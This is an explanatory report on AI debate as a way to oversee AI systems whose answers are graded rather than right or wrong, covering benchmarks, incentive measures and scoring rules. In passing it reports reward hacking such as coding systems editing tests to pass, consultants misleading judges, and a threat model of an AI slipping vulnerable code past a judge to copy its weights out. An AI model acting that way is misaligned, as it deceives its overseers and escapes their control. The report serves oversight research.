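# AI debate for graded answers: oversight when outputs carry scores or utilities instead of right-or-wrong labels

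## Debate as a way to oversee AI, and where it assumes yes or no

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue against each other, and a judge (a person or a weaker AI model) reads the arguments and gives a verdict, which developers can use to train the systems. Most of the theory and experiments treat the disputed answer as either right or wrong, even though plans, essays and pieces of research are better or worse by degrees.

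Suppose a city's education department asks an AI system for a plan to find out whether free school meals raise attendance. One possible plan surveys 2,000 families once and compares children who take the meals with children who do not. Another follows attendance records in 40 schools that join the programme at different dates. The second plan is probably better, because families who sign up for free meals differ from other families in many other ways, but it takes longer, and someone could still carry it out badly. A sensible examiner would score the two plans, perhaps at 45 and 75 out of 100, rather than mark one wrong and the other right. An answer that can be better or worse by degrees is called a graded answer. A department without statisticians cannot assign those scores reliably on its own. Debate might help, but the guarantees and test results for debate mostly concern answers that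 are either right or wrong.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) motivates its theory with a similar example, an AI agent that carries out a research project in the quantitative social sciences. Such a project involves many decisions with several plausible options. It also has unwritten requirements, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analysing whichever looks most surprising. Even an expert would find the full output very hard to judge directly.

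### Why plain feedback is not enough

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot fully check alone. It is needed because developers train current systems using judgements of their outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and those judgements are used to train a second model that computes the rewards. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model's judgement serves as the reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that human labels are expensive and machine labels can be brittle.

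The deeper problem is that a system trained this way learns to please whoever gives the reward. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if annotators cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models merely to sound truthful. This problem is generally called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward by exploiting errors in it, without doing the task better. Li and colleagues mention coding systems that edit test cases so that the tests always pass. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues), on work at OpenAI in late 2019, describes an agent in a three-dimensional simulator whose wrong behaviour looked right in the flat video clip shown to the human evaluator. The same could easily happen with the school-meals plan, since a plan can include plenty of statistical vocabulary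 and a confident timetable while comparing the wrong families.

Debate adds an opponent who gains by exposing the flaw. To test whether the opponent makes a difference, experimenters need a version without one, which Michael and colleagues introduced as consultancy. A single AI or human expert argues for one answer, which is right half the time, while the judge asks questions and then decides. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the expert is openly dishonest whenever it is arguing for the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that ordinary chatbot use works in much the same way, with one person hearing one model and deciding whether to accept its answer.

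### The 2018 protocol

The proposal itself comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. In its simplest version the game has five parts:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent wins.
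5. The game is zero-sum, so one agent gains only what the other loses, and each agent tries to maximise its probability of winning.

Developers would train the agents by self-play, as with Go programs, by having a model argue against a copy of itself. The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone). They treat whether it holds in a given setting as an empirical question. After training, the system can stop after the second step and simply answer.

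The five steps do not restrict the answer to yes or no. The paper's main example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she should lose, because she has conceded that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

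The answers in the holiday example differ in quality. If the judge can rank any two destinations, a two-turn debate is enough to find the best one under perfect play, because any weaker opening proposal loses to a better one. Nobody has to list every destination or consideration. Irving and colleagues also allow answers too long for the judge to read, such as a 100-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing. The agents commit to their documents at the start and reveal small parts as the argument requires. Irving and colleagues allow for degrees of usefulness too, since they suggest telling the judge to reward the agent who said "the most useful true thing".

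So the school-meals question fits the protocol as written. Alice proposes the survey, and Bob proposes the staggered comparison. Alice objects that some of the 40 schools keep poor attendance records, and Bob answers that the other schools are enough. The judge then names a winner.

### The question, the positions and the verdict

The original game was not limited to yes-or-no answers. The yes-or-no assumptions entered at separate points and for separate reasons, and calling them all "binary" tends to obscure the differences.

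One point is the question, and here the proofs are responsible. To get a theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm H that reads a statement and returns a single bit, true or false. Alice looks for a move that makes H return "true" whatever Bob replies, Bob looks for a reply that spoils it, and so on. In symbols, the debate decides whether

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

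where q is the question, the x's are the agents' statements, ∃ means "there is a statement such that" and ∀ means "for every statement". If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who merely checks one agent's answer reaches only the class NP, which most computer scientists believe to be much smaller. The problems in the theorem are decision problems: each instance has the answer yes or the answer no.

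Later theory kept the yes-or-no form. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), the judge decides whether the transcript proves that the answer to x is y. Li and colleagues start with an open-ended research project, but they also turn it into yes-or-no claims. Alice defends the finished paper and Bob looks for flaws. When Bob disputes a claim, such as that a modelling assumption is justified, Alice breaks it into smaller claims, each stating that a particular published paper is correct and supports the assumption. The majority of these decides whether the disputed claim stands. This is a good way to find errors, but a study can pass every check and still be mediocre. The debate won't show this unless someone turns quality into a claim, such as "this plan deserves at least 70 marks".

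Irving and colleagues wanted agents to choose freely what to argue for, and stressed that no agent has to lie. In their own experiment, however, they fixed one agent as honest and the other as a liar. They reasoned that if an honest agent beats any liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and an agent trained to play well would end up honest. The agents saw an image of a handwritten digit, which the judge, a small image classifier, did not see. Each agent declared a digit, the agents took turns revealing single pixels, and the judge chose between the two declared digits. Although the question had ten possible answers, the judge was therefore always choosing between a true one and a false one. The judge on its own identified 59.4% of the images from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest agent won on 88.9% of the images.

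Experiments with language models kept the fixed roles and also narrowed the questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not see. It kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated unambiguous. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help; model judges reached 76%, 54% and 48%. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the design to nine datasets, cutting multiple-choice questions down to the correct answer and one other. Debate beat consultancy throughout. Compared with a judge answering alone,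 debate clearly helped only where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not.

Experimenters chose two-option questions because they already knew which option was right and could count how often the judge picked it. Research plans have no known right answer, so nobody can say whether a judge who preferred a survey to another method made a mistake.

Some debate experiments have excluded questions without clearly correct answers. Kenton and colleagues left out the business ethics category of a general-knowledge test for this reason. Barnes and colleagues wanted physics problems with "clearly one right answer", but ran into trouble with several candidates when they noticed a reasonable case for a different answer while inventing dishonest arguments. Some ambiguous questions remained despite the filtering. Kenton and colleagues read twelve debates that their strongest judge had got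 wrong on a test of common misconceptions. They found that in six, the question was naturally ambiguous and the dishonest debater had won by choosing a convenient reading of it.

The design is still in use. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave each debater either a true or a false statement about a little-known technology. They also required each debater to follow a line of reasoning that matched its side, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not raise it.

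In the basic game the judge names one winner, and Irving and colleagues noted that this gives a debater who expects to lose a strong reason to gamble. If Alice's survey is clearly the weaker plan, she may as well claim that the attendance records do not exist, since a failed bluff leaves her no worse off than losing without one. They suggested that the judge could instead award Alice any score a between −1 and 1 and give Bob −a, so that she has a reason to avoid gambles that lower her expected score. They also acknowledged, in discussing how to offset the advantage of moving first, that it was unclear how to ask people for such scores.

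### Relaxing one without the others

The school-meals case shows that these choices are independent. The department could ask the open question, "How should we study this?", while an organiser assigns one debater the plan that outside experts prefer and the other a worse plan, and the judge names a winner. The question is then open-ended, but the assigned sides and the verdict are still binary. Barnes and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which the dishonest debater defends an answer that is "clearly worse" and the judge decides whether a claim is more accurate and helpful with or without an objection attached.

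The department could also ask "Is the survey plan adequate, yes or no?" and let each debater pick its side. Both might say no and then compete over who explains it better. In what Kenton and colleagues call open debate, only one debater chooses its side, arguing for the answer it would have given anyway. The other has to oppose it, and the judge still picks one of two options.

The department could instead keep the yes-or-no question and the assigned sides but ask the judge for probabilities, as Michael and colleagues did in 2023. Their judges gave each answer a probability, and each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability for their side. A debater who raised that probability from 60% to 80% gained about 0.4 points, although their side would have won a yes-or-no verdict at either probability.

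In this last arrangement, the debate is still about a yes-or-no question rather than a graded answer. A judge who reports 70% after a debate on whether the survey plan is adequate is stating how confident they are that it is adequate, not giving it 70 marks out of 100. The judge could be 95% sure that each of two plans is adequate even if one is worth twice as much to the department. Naming only a winner does compare the plans, but it doesn't show whether the better one leads by one mark or by fifty.

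For graded answers, each possible answer needs its own value. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposed this in its closing paragraph, though its own tests used school arithmetic problems with one right and one wrong answer each. Its framework is built around a measure of how much more a protocol rewards arguing for the truth than against it, and could in principle cover any task whose possible answers carry values. True and false become the special case where the values are +1 and −1, and other tasks can use quality ratings or utilities.

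## Measuring whether a debate rewards better answers

Whether debate favours better answers depends on the reward a system gets for arguing for each one. At a workshop of the ICLR 2025 machine-learning conference, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues presented their benchmark as a replacement for counting how often the judge is right. A judge can be right almost all the time under a protocol that gives the AI no reason to be honest.

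### Why the judge's accuracy misleads

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' clearest example is an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which an AI picks whichever answer it likes and the judge always believes it. When they tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a sample of grade-school maths word problems from GSM8K, it chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed it would be right just as often, and would probably outscore a weak judge who had listened carefully to a debate. Yet OpenTrust provides no oversight, because the judge would also believe a later model that lied.

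The usual comparison with consultancy has a different weakness. When the consultant's side is assigned at random, the judge hears only the wrong side half the time, so a win for debate just shows that hearing both sides is better than this. Letting the consultant choose its side removes the handicap, but the result then depends again on how honest today's models are.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* keeps the freely chosen answers but changes the statistic used to score the judge. A proposer writes its own solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and the judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. Without a critic, judges tend to side with the proposer, so plain accuracy would overstate their skill whenever the proposer is usually right. The experimenters therefore used macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions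 and gives both equal weight. Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy on three of five pairs of models and made no difference on the other two. On the three pairs that improved, judges endorsed wrong solutions less often, by 7.3 to 10.0 points. This measure is useful for training because endorsing a wrong solution rewards it, but it still depends on which mistakes the proposer makes, and the labels are still binary.

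Accuracy is still a common measure. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang (2026) reports 62.1% judging accuracy for a cooperative protocol and 49.2% for standard debate. Neither percentage measures how much a system would gain or lose by deceiving the judge.

### The agent score difference

The proposed replacement is the agent score difference (ASD). An experimenter runs the protocol twice on the same question. In one run the agent argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer the probability p(true). In the other run the agent argues for the false answer, and the judge ends up giving the false answer the probability p(false). Then

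ASD = log p(true) − log p(false).

A positive result means that honesty is rewarded more than lying. If the judge believes the honest agent with probability 0.8 and the lying agent with probability 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities add up to 1.4 because they come from separate conversations, and a gullible judge can find both agents convincing.

This example also shows that the judge's accuracy can vary widely while the incentive stays the same. She leans towards whatever the agent says, so she is right half the time if an organiser assigns the sides at random and always right if the agent always tells the truth. The ASD is 0.29 in both cases. Under OpenTrust, the ASD is log 1 − log 1 = 0, as it should be.

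The two runs are the same only when identical debaters speak simultaneously, because the judge then reads the same transcript whichever debater is being scored. In that case p(false) = 1 − p(true), and the ASD is another way of writing the judge's score. So the older experiments measured roughly the right thing for debate, but their comparisons with consultancy were flawed.

An incentive matters only if the agent responds to it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues model the response with a softmax rule, in which the agent argues for the truth with probability

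q = exp(ASD/β) / (1 + exp(ASD/β)).

The temperature β sets how strongly the score affects the agent's choice. When β is close to zero, the agent always takes the side with the higher score, and when β is very large, it chooses either side with equal probability. With the ASD of 0.29, the agent tells the truth 57% of the time at β = 1 and about 95% of the time at β = 0.1. The agent's average reward when it chooses this way is its expected agent score, which the benchmark uses to measure how capable or persuasive the agent is.

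### What the 2025 experiment found

The experiment used 100 GSM8K questions and a single judge, GPT-4o mini, a small model with no calculator. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote a plausible wrong solution to each problem. It was told to prefer conceptual mistakes because an opponent with a calculator would catch bad arithmetic immediately.

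The benchmark compared four kinds of protocol. Debate and consultancy each ran for two or four turns. In the third, called "Propaganda", a single agent made one argument and the judge replied with a probability. This protocol stands in for ordinary RLHF. In the fourth, the judge answered alone, so the agent's best strategy was to guess what the judge already believed.

The logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero, so the published results use squared errors (the Brier score) instead. The formula then simplifies to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)), which lies between −2 and 2. The expected judge score in the table, where zero is perfect, measures how accurate the judge's own probabilities are, weighted by how often the softmax agent would argue for each side.

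| Protocol | ASD | Expected judge score |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | −0.16 to −0.14 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | −0.24 |
| One-sided argument | 1.23 | −0.34 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | −0.63 to −0.55 |

Debate scored highest on both measures, but its lead over the judge alone is modest. An ASD of 1.24 means that the unaided judge gave the correct answer a probability of about 81% on average. The debate figures correspond to roughly 84% to 86%. Neither the number of turns nor whether debaters spoke simultaneously or in sequence made a significant difference. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that school arithmetic is too simple for longer debates to help.

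The drop under consultancy is more striking. The incentive was about the same when the judge read a single one-sided argument as when it relied on its own opinion, but most of it disappeared when the judge conversed with the same kind of agent. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that the interaction lets the consultant "gaslight" the judge. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker recalls a similar problem in earlier consultancy tests, where an AI judge believed the arguing AI about 90% of the time. If a judge believes the AI that often whichever side it argues, the ASD is close to zero. The experimenters later trained a better-calibrated judge, so consultancy's poor results may be partly due to the judge.

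In the benchmark's comparison of agents, higher expected agent scores in debate were associated with higher ASDs. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues take this as a sign that debate may keep working as models improve.

This trend is weak evidence, because part of it follows from how the scores are defined. When identical debaters speak simultaneously, with log scores and β = 1, the expected agent score equals p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), where p is the judge's probability for the truth. If the judge already leans towards the truth, any rise in her confidence raises both this score and the ASD. The same holds for Brier scores. One-sided argument also showed a positive trend, without this built-in link, and consultancy showed no consistent trend.

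Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiment as small and demonstrative. They also note a deeper limit, which is that the honest and dishonest agents were the same models under different instructions. The prompts told them to defend the assigned answer whether or not they believed it. The results carry over to real deception only if a model instructed to be dishonest argues much as a deceptive model would. Experimenters can also test a protocol only in subjects where somebody already knows the answers, and it might not do well in others.

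### From true and false to values

The two-run design doesn't require one of the answers to be false. The agent could argue for a good plan in one run and a mediocre plan in the other, and the experimenter could compare the rewards. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed this extension but gave no formula. Subtracting one reward from the other is enough for two answers, but with ten plans there are ten rewards and ten values, and it isn't obvious how to combine them.

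The derivation below is an extension made here, not a result of theirs. Let v(a) be the value of answer a, meaning how good it really is, and let r(a) be the protocol reward, meaning what the agent earns by arguing for it. Suppose the agent chooses answers by the same softmax rule as before, now over many answers:

π(a) = exp(b·r(a)) / Σ exp(b·r(a′)),

where the sum runs over all available answers. The number b is the pressure towards higher reward, and it equals 1/β in the earlier notation. At b = 0 every answer is equally likely. As b grows, the agent settles on the answer with the highest reward.

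The natural thing to ask is whether a little more pressure makes the agent's answers better. Raising b slightly makes an answer more likely if it pays more than the current average, and less likely if it pays less:

dπ(a)/db = π(a) · (r(a) − E[r]).

Here E means the average over the agent's current choices. Multiplying both sides by v(a) and adding up over all the answers gives

dE[v]/db = E[r·v] − E[r]·E[v] = Cov(r, v).

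As pressure toward higher reward increases, the average value of the answers rises at a rate equal to the covariance between reward and value. If better answers tend to get higher rewards, extra pressure raises the average value, at least at first.

When one true answer is worth +1 and one false answer is worth −1, the covariance is a multiple of the original measure, the reward difference ASD. If the agent argues for the truth with probability p, the covariance is 2p(1 − p) × ASD, which is ASD/2 when both answers are equally likely. At p = 0.95 it is less than a tenth of the ASD, because an agent that nearly always argues for the truth has little room to improve.

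The identity is well known, and only its use for extending the ASD is new. RLHF usually penalizes drift from the starting model, and the ideal result of training with this penalty is the starting model's probabilities multiplied by exp(b·r) and rescaled. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves an exact formula for how any quantity changes under this reweighting, which is a covariance like the identity. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the derivative form to track how fast probability moves into a set of hard cases.

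Real training only approximates this path. In debate, the opponent is also learning, so the reward for defending a weak plan may fall as opponents get better at attacking it. A covariance measured at one point in training may therefore not hold later.

### When the measures disagree

Suppose the education department has four plans for its school-meals study. The department would learn nothing from Plan A. Plan C is decent and beautifully written. Plan D is the best, but its argument is hard to follow.

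| Plan | Value v | Protocol reward r |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The rewards put five of the six pairs of plans in the right order, reversing only C and D. If the agent starts by choosing among the plans at random, the average value is 0.575, the average reward is 0.525 and the covariance between value and reward is about +0.08. The protocol looks good on both pair ordering and covariance. But an agent that fully maximises its reward always proposes C, which is worth 0.7. The regret, meaning the value of the best available answer minus the value of the answer the protocol leads the agent to give, is 0.3.

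As b rises from 0, the average value climbs from 0.575 to about 0.64 at b = 1 and peaks at about 0.73 near b = 5. It then falls towards 0.7, because the agent stops choosing D as well as the bad plans. The covariance has turned negative by then, since it depends on which answers the agent still considers. The average value also rises and then falls under best-of-n sampling, where the department draws n plans at random and keeps the one with the highest reward. It is 0.77 with four draws (repeats allowed) and 0.72 with ten.

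Plan C is still better than a random choice, but a rare answer can do much more damage. In a worked example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), two answers worth 0.9 and 0.6 each appear 49% of the time, and a third, worth 0.4, appears 2% of the time. Their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, respectively. Reward and value are positively correlated in the model's normal output because the third answer hardly ever appears. Full optimisation nevertheless selects that answer, which has the highest reward, and the average value drops from 0.743 to 0.4.

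In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on this pattern. A reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed was a reasonable proxy for short commutes until the system optimised it. They found the same breakdown in simulations of pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and in RLHF. None of these settings involved debate, but a debate score is also a proxy reward.

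A better scoring rule cannot remove the problem altogether. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. The paper proves that, over all possible randomised policies, this holds only in trivial cases, such as when one of the two rewards is constant. Researchers therefore have to state which starting model and how much optimisation their benchmark results cover.

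Rank agreement, covariance and regret can also come apart in the other direction. Here are three ways of rewarding the same four plans:

| Rewards for A, B, C, D | Pairs in the right order | Covariance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 | 5 of 6 | 0.081 | 0.3 |
| 0.500, 0.501, 0.502, 0.503 | 6 of 6 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 | 3 of 6 | 0.025 | 0 |

The rewards in the middle row rank everything perfectly but barely distinguish the plans, so a system would learn from them very slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, that however accurate a reward model is, training takes a long time if the rewards vary little across the answers the system is likely to give. In their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, systems sometimes learned better from a proxy than from the true reward because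 the proxy's rewards differed more between answers. They also show that the best reward model for one language model can be a poor choice for another.

Covariance reflects this spread, but it also depends on the units. Doubling every reward doubles the covariance without changing any rankings. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) notes the same dependence in its analysis of the gain from a small amount of steering. Comparing two protocols by covariance therefore requires putting their rewards on a common scale first. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of the rewards and the values gives the correlation, which is 0.78 for the original four rewards.

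The spread doesn't matter for best-of-n sampling. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer. This score is badly calibrated, but it selects the same answers as the true reward would.

The right measure depends on how the developer will use the verdicts. Rank agreement suits choosing between two drafts, or cases where graders can put values in order but can't tell how far apart they are. Covariance suits the start of training from a known model, because it predicts whether the first steps will help. Regret suits heavy training, or picking the top answer out of thousands, because it is unaffected by the ranking of answers the system will never give.

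Evidence from ordinary reward models supports measuring ranking accuracy and regret separately. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that the two correlate, but that policies trained on similarly accurate reward models could have quite different regret. The correlation was generally stronger for best-of-n sampling than for PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

Sudhir, first author of the debate benchmark, has since moved towards regret as well. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) studies decisions in which every option has a utility. Copies of an AI take turns offering information to a human evaluator until no copy expects to gain by adding more. The evaluator then uses everything she has learned to judge how much each copy's contribution improved her decision, and rewards the copy accordingly. A misleading argument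 should earn little reward, because a later copy can gain by correcting it.

The scheme can still fail when defending the truth has a high cost. In one of Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's examples, a low-cost argument correctly favours option 1, a low-cost rebuttal wrongly favours option 0, and answering the rebuttal has a cost of 100, so no copy offers the correct argument. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore hope to prove a limit on the shortfall, the gap between the value of the best information the AI could have given and the value of what it gives, but they have not yet done so. They suggest comparing oversight protocols by the size of this shortfall. They report no graded version of the ASD experiment.

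### What a graded benchmark would need

The hardest requirement is a set of answers whose values people trust. On GSM8K, the answer key provides those values. For the school-meals plans, the department would need to get them from experts who know more than the judge or from completed studies. It would need values for many plans per question, including unusual ones, because a rare plan can determine the regret.

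If graders make random mistakes in those values, unrelated to the reward, the covariance is still right on average, but rank agreement moves towards 50%. Regret tends to come out too high, because the plan with the highest grade is often one that the graders happened to overrate. Mistakes that the experts share with the judge are worse. If both overrate confident prose, Plan C gets a high value as well as a high reward, and the fault doesn't show up in any of the measures.

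Rank agreement uses only the order of the scores, but covariance and regret also depend on the distances between them. They treat the step from 0.6 to 0.7 as a third of the step from 0.7 to 1.0, and anyone who uses them has to be willing to defend that ratio. Equal differences in examination marks, for example, don't necessarily represent equal differences in quality.

Getting mediocre answers for the agents to defend is also difficult. Experimenters can easily tell a model to defend a particular wrong number, but asking it to write a plan that would score 0.6 is much less likely to work. The model may write an excellent plan with one blunder that any opponent would spot, whereas real mediocre plans tend to have several small faults that their writers did not notice. A safer approach would be to collect plans from models and people of varying ability, have experts grade them, and only then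 assign agents to defend them. Experimenters could also damage a good plan in known ways, such as by removing its comparison group, though experts would still have to judge how much worse this made it.

The reward for a plan also depends on its opponent, since plan B may look excellent next to A but poor next to D. To get a single r(a), the experimenter could average over all opponents, which takes six debates for four plans and 45 for ten, or have each plan face a critic who defends no plan of its own. These choices can change the ranking of protocols, so benchmark designers should fix them in advance, along with how the judge turns a debate into a score.

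With rewards and values for enough answers, anyone could compute the whole curve of average value against b, as in the four-plan example, without training a model.

The curve would only be a forecast, because training can produce answers outside the collection. But a developer could compare it with the results of a small training run.

### The worst case

All of these numbers are averages over questions or can easily be averaged. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that later work should also look at the worst ASD a protocol produces. They worry about a highly capable AI that needs to succeed only once. A single piece of vulnerable code that the judge misses might let it copy its own weights out of the developer's control.

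A high average ASD can hide questions on which a protocol rewards lying. For example, a protocol with a Brier ASD of 1.6 on 95 questions and −1.5 on another five would average about 1.45. That is higher than any protocol in the 2025 experiment, even though this one would strongly reward lying on one question in twenty.

For graded answers, worst-case regret is probably the better version. A negative ASD shows that the lie scores higher, but not how much harm it does. Rewarding a slightly clumsy survey over a neat one does little harm, but rewarding a plan that publishes the attendance records of named children does a great deal.

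The worst case is much harder to measure than the average. The lowest score among 100 questions may come from one odd verdict, so the experimenter should repeat the debates that went badly before attributing the result to the protocol. The minimum also tends to be lower on a larger test, which makes it unfair to compare protocols on tests of different sizes. A random test can easily miss rare failures. If a protocol fails on one question in 1,000, a random test of 100 questions has about a 90% chance of including no failures. It is better to search for failures deliberately, for example by training an agent to find answers that score far higher than they deserve.

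## How debaters can argue over a score

Every measure of a graded debate depends on the protocol reward r(a), so someone has to decide how to compute it. In Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' software, a protocol is a short program that takes the answer an agent argues for and returns a reward. This program is easy to write for a yes-or-no question, because the reward can be based on the probability the judge gives the agent's side. For a plan worth 75 out of 100, it is less obvious what two debaters should say, what the judge should return and how each debater should be rewarded.

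Debaters can argue over a score in at least five ways. The published versions mostly concern answers that are right or wrong, so the worked figures and incentive arguments below were derived for this report unless a source is named.

### Repeated threshold questions

The simplest approach is to run several yes-or-no debates. If a plan's value lies between 0 and 1, the first question is whether the plan is worth at least 0.5. Alice argues that it is, Bob argues that it isn't, and the judge answers yes or no. The next question uses 0.75 if the judge said yes and 0.25 if the judge said no. Each verdict halves the remaining range, so seven verdicts locate the value to within 1/128, less than one point on a 100-point scale.

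Complexity theorists use the same method. Azar and Micali (2012) recall in *Rational Proofs* that one can find the best possible score using a program that only checks whether some solution scores at least k, by repeatedly halving the range of k. Unlike human or AI judges, that program never makes mistakes.

Suppose the judge gets each question wrong 5% of the time, independently. The chance that all seven verdicts are right is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. Early mistakes shift the estimate the most. If the plan is worth 0.9 and the judge says no to the first question, the remaining questions cover only the lower half of the scale, and even six correct verdicts leave the estimate just under 0.5. A mistake on the last question moves the estimate by about one mark. In general, a single wrong verdict on question k can shift the estimate by up to 1/2ᵏ.

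A flat 5% error rate is too pessimistic in one respect. Judges presumably make most of their mistakes when the value is close to the threshold, and those mistakes have little effect on the final score. For example, a plan worth 0.52 that fails the first question still ends up near 0.5. However, the assumption that errors are independent is optimistic. If it held, the department could hold three debates on each question and take the majority verdict. This would require 21 debates, but it would cut the error rate to about 0.7% and raise the chance of seven correct verdicts to 95%. The extra debates would not help if the same rhetorical trick fooled the judge every time.

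The points for each debate must also be set so that a debater can't gain by losing on purpose. Say that each win earns one point, that Alice always argues for "at least", and that her plan is worth 0.52. Against an accurate judge, she wins only two of the seven debates. But if she deliberately loses the first, all the remaining thresholds are below 0.5 and she wins the other six, which triples her points but leaves her plan underrated. Making the first debate worth 1/2 point, the second 1/4, and so on removes this incentive. Alice's total then equals the bottom of the final range, and later wins can't make up for losing the first debate. Azar and Micali address a similar problem, in which an expert who faces several questions lies on the first to earn more on the rest. They shrink the later rewards until no future gain can make up for the loss from an earlier lie.

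This design lets us apply existing work on yes-or-no debate to each question separately, but the judge must know what 0.7 means. The department could help by tying marks to examples, so that "at least 0.7" means "at least as good as last year's evaluation of breakfast clubs".

### Rival numbers

The debaters could also argue about the number directly. Alice says that the plan is worth 0.8 and Bob says 0.6. After they argue, someone rates the plan, perhaps the judge or an expert whom the department picks at random from a panel. The debater whose number is closer to the rating earns 1 and the other earns 0. After training, the system states a number.

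This contest draws both debaters towards the median rating. Suppose three experts would rate the plan 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and each is equally likely to be picked. A debater who says 0.8 beats any lower number when the rating is 0.8 or 0.9, and any higher number when it is 0.2 or 0.8, so they win at least two times in three against an opponent who says anything else. A debater who states the mean, about 0.63, will usually lose to one who says 0.8.

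The median doesn't depend on how low the low rating is. If the dissenting expert had rated the plan 0 because it would publish the names of absent children, the mean would fall to 0.57 and the median would still be 0.8. This also prevents one careless expert from lowering the median, so whether a developer should use the mean or the median depends on why the experts disagree.

When the outcome is yes or no, the same contest pushes debaters to report 0% or 100%. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, the debater with the higher number has a 60% chance of winning, so each tries to go above the other until both say 100%. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) warns that winner-take-all contests can encourage forecasters to take big risks instead of reporting what they believe. According to *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024),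 Lichtendahl and Winkler first showed in 2007 that forecasters who want the best chance of winning make their reports more extreme.

The usual way to get honest numbers is a scoring rule, a formula that pays someone according to their report and what then happens, whatever anyone else reported. A rule S is strictly proper if the truth is the only report that maximises expected pay. In Azar and Micali's notation, for a true distribution D and any other distribution D′,

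Σ D(ω)·S(D, ω) > Σ D(ω)·S(D′, ω),

where the sums run over the possible outcomes ω. The logarithmic and Brier scores used in debate experiments are both strictly proper.

For a single rating y and a report x, the department could use the quadratic rule and pay 1 − (x − y)². The expected payment is then

1 − Var(y) − (x − E[y])²,

which is highest when x equals the mean, E[y]. With the three experts above, saying 0.63 earns 0.904 on average and saying 0.8 earns 0.877. If the department paid 1 − |x − y| instead, the best report would be the median again. So whoever picks the payment formula also picks which number the system will learn to give.

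A second debater can still take part. If Alice earned her quadratic score minus Bob's, and Bob earned the reverse, the game would be zero-sum. Each would still do best by stating the mean, as long as neither could influence the rating.

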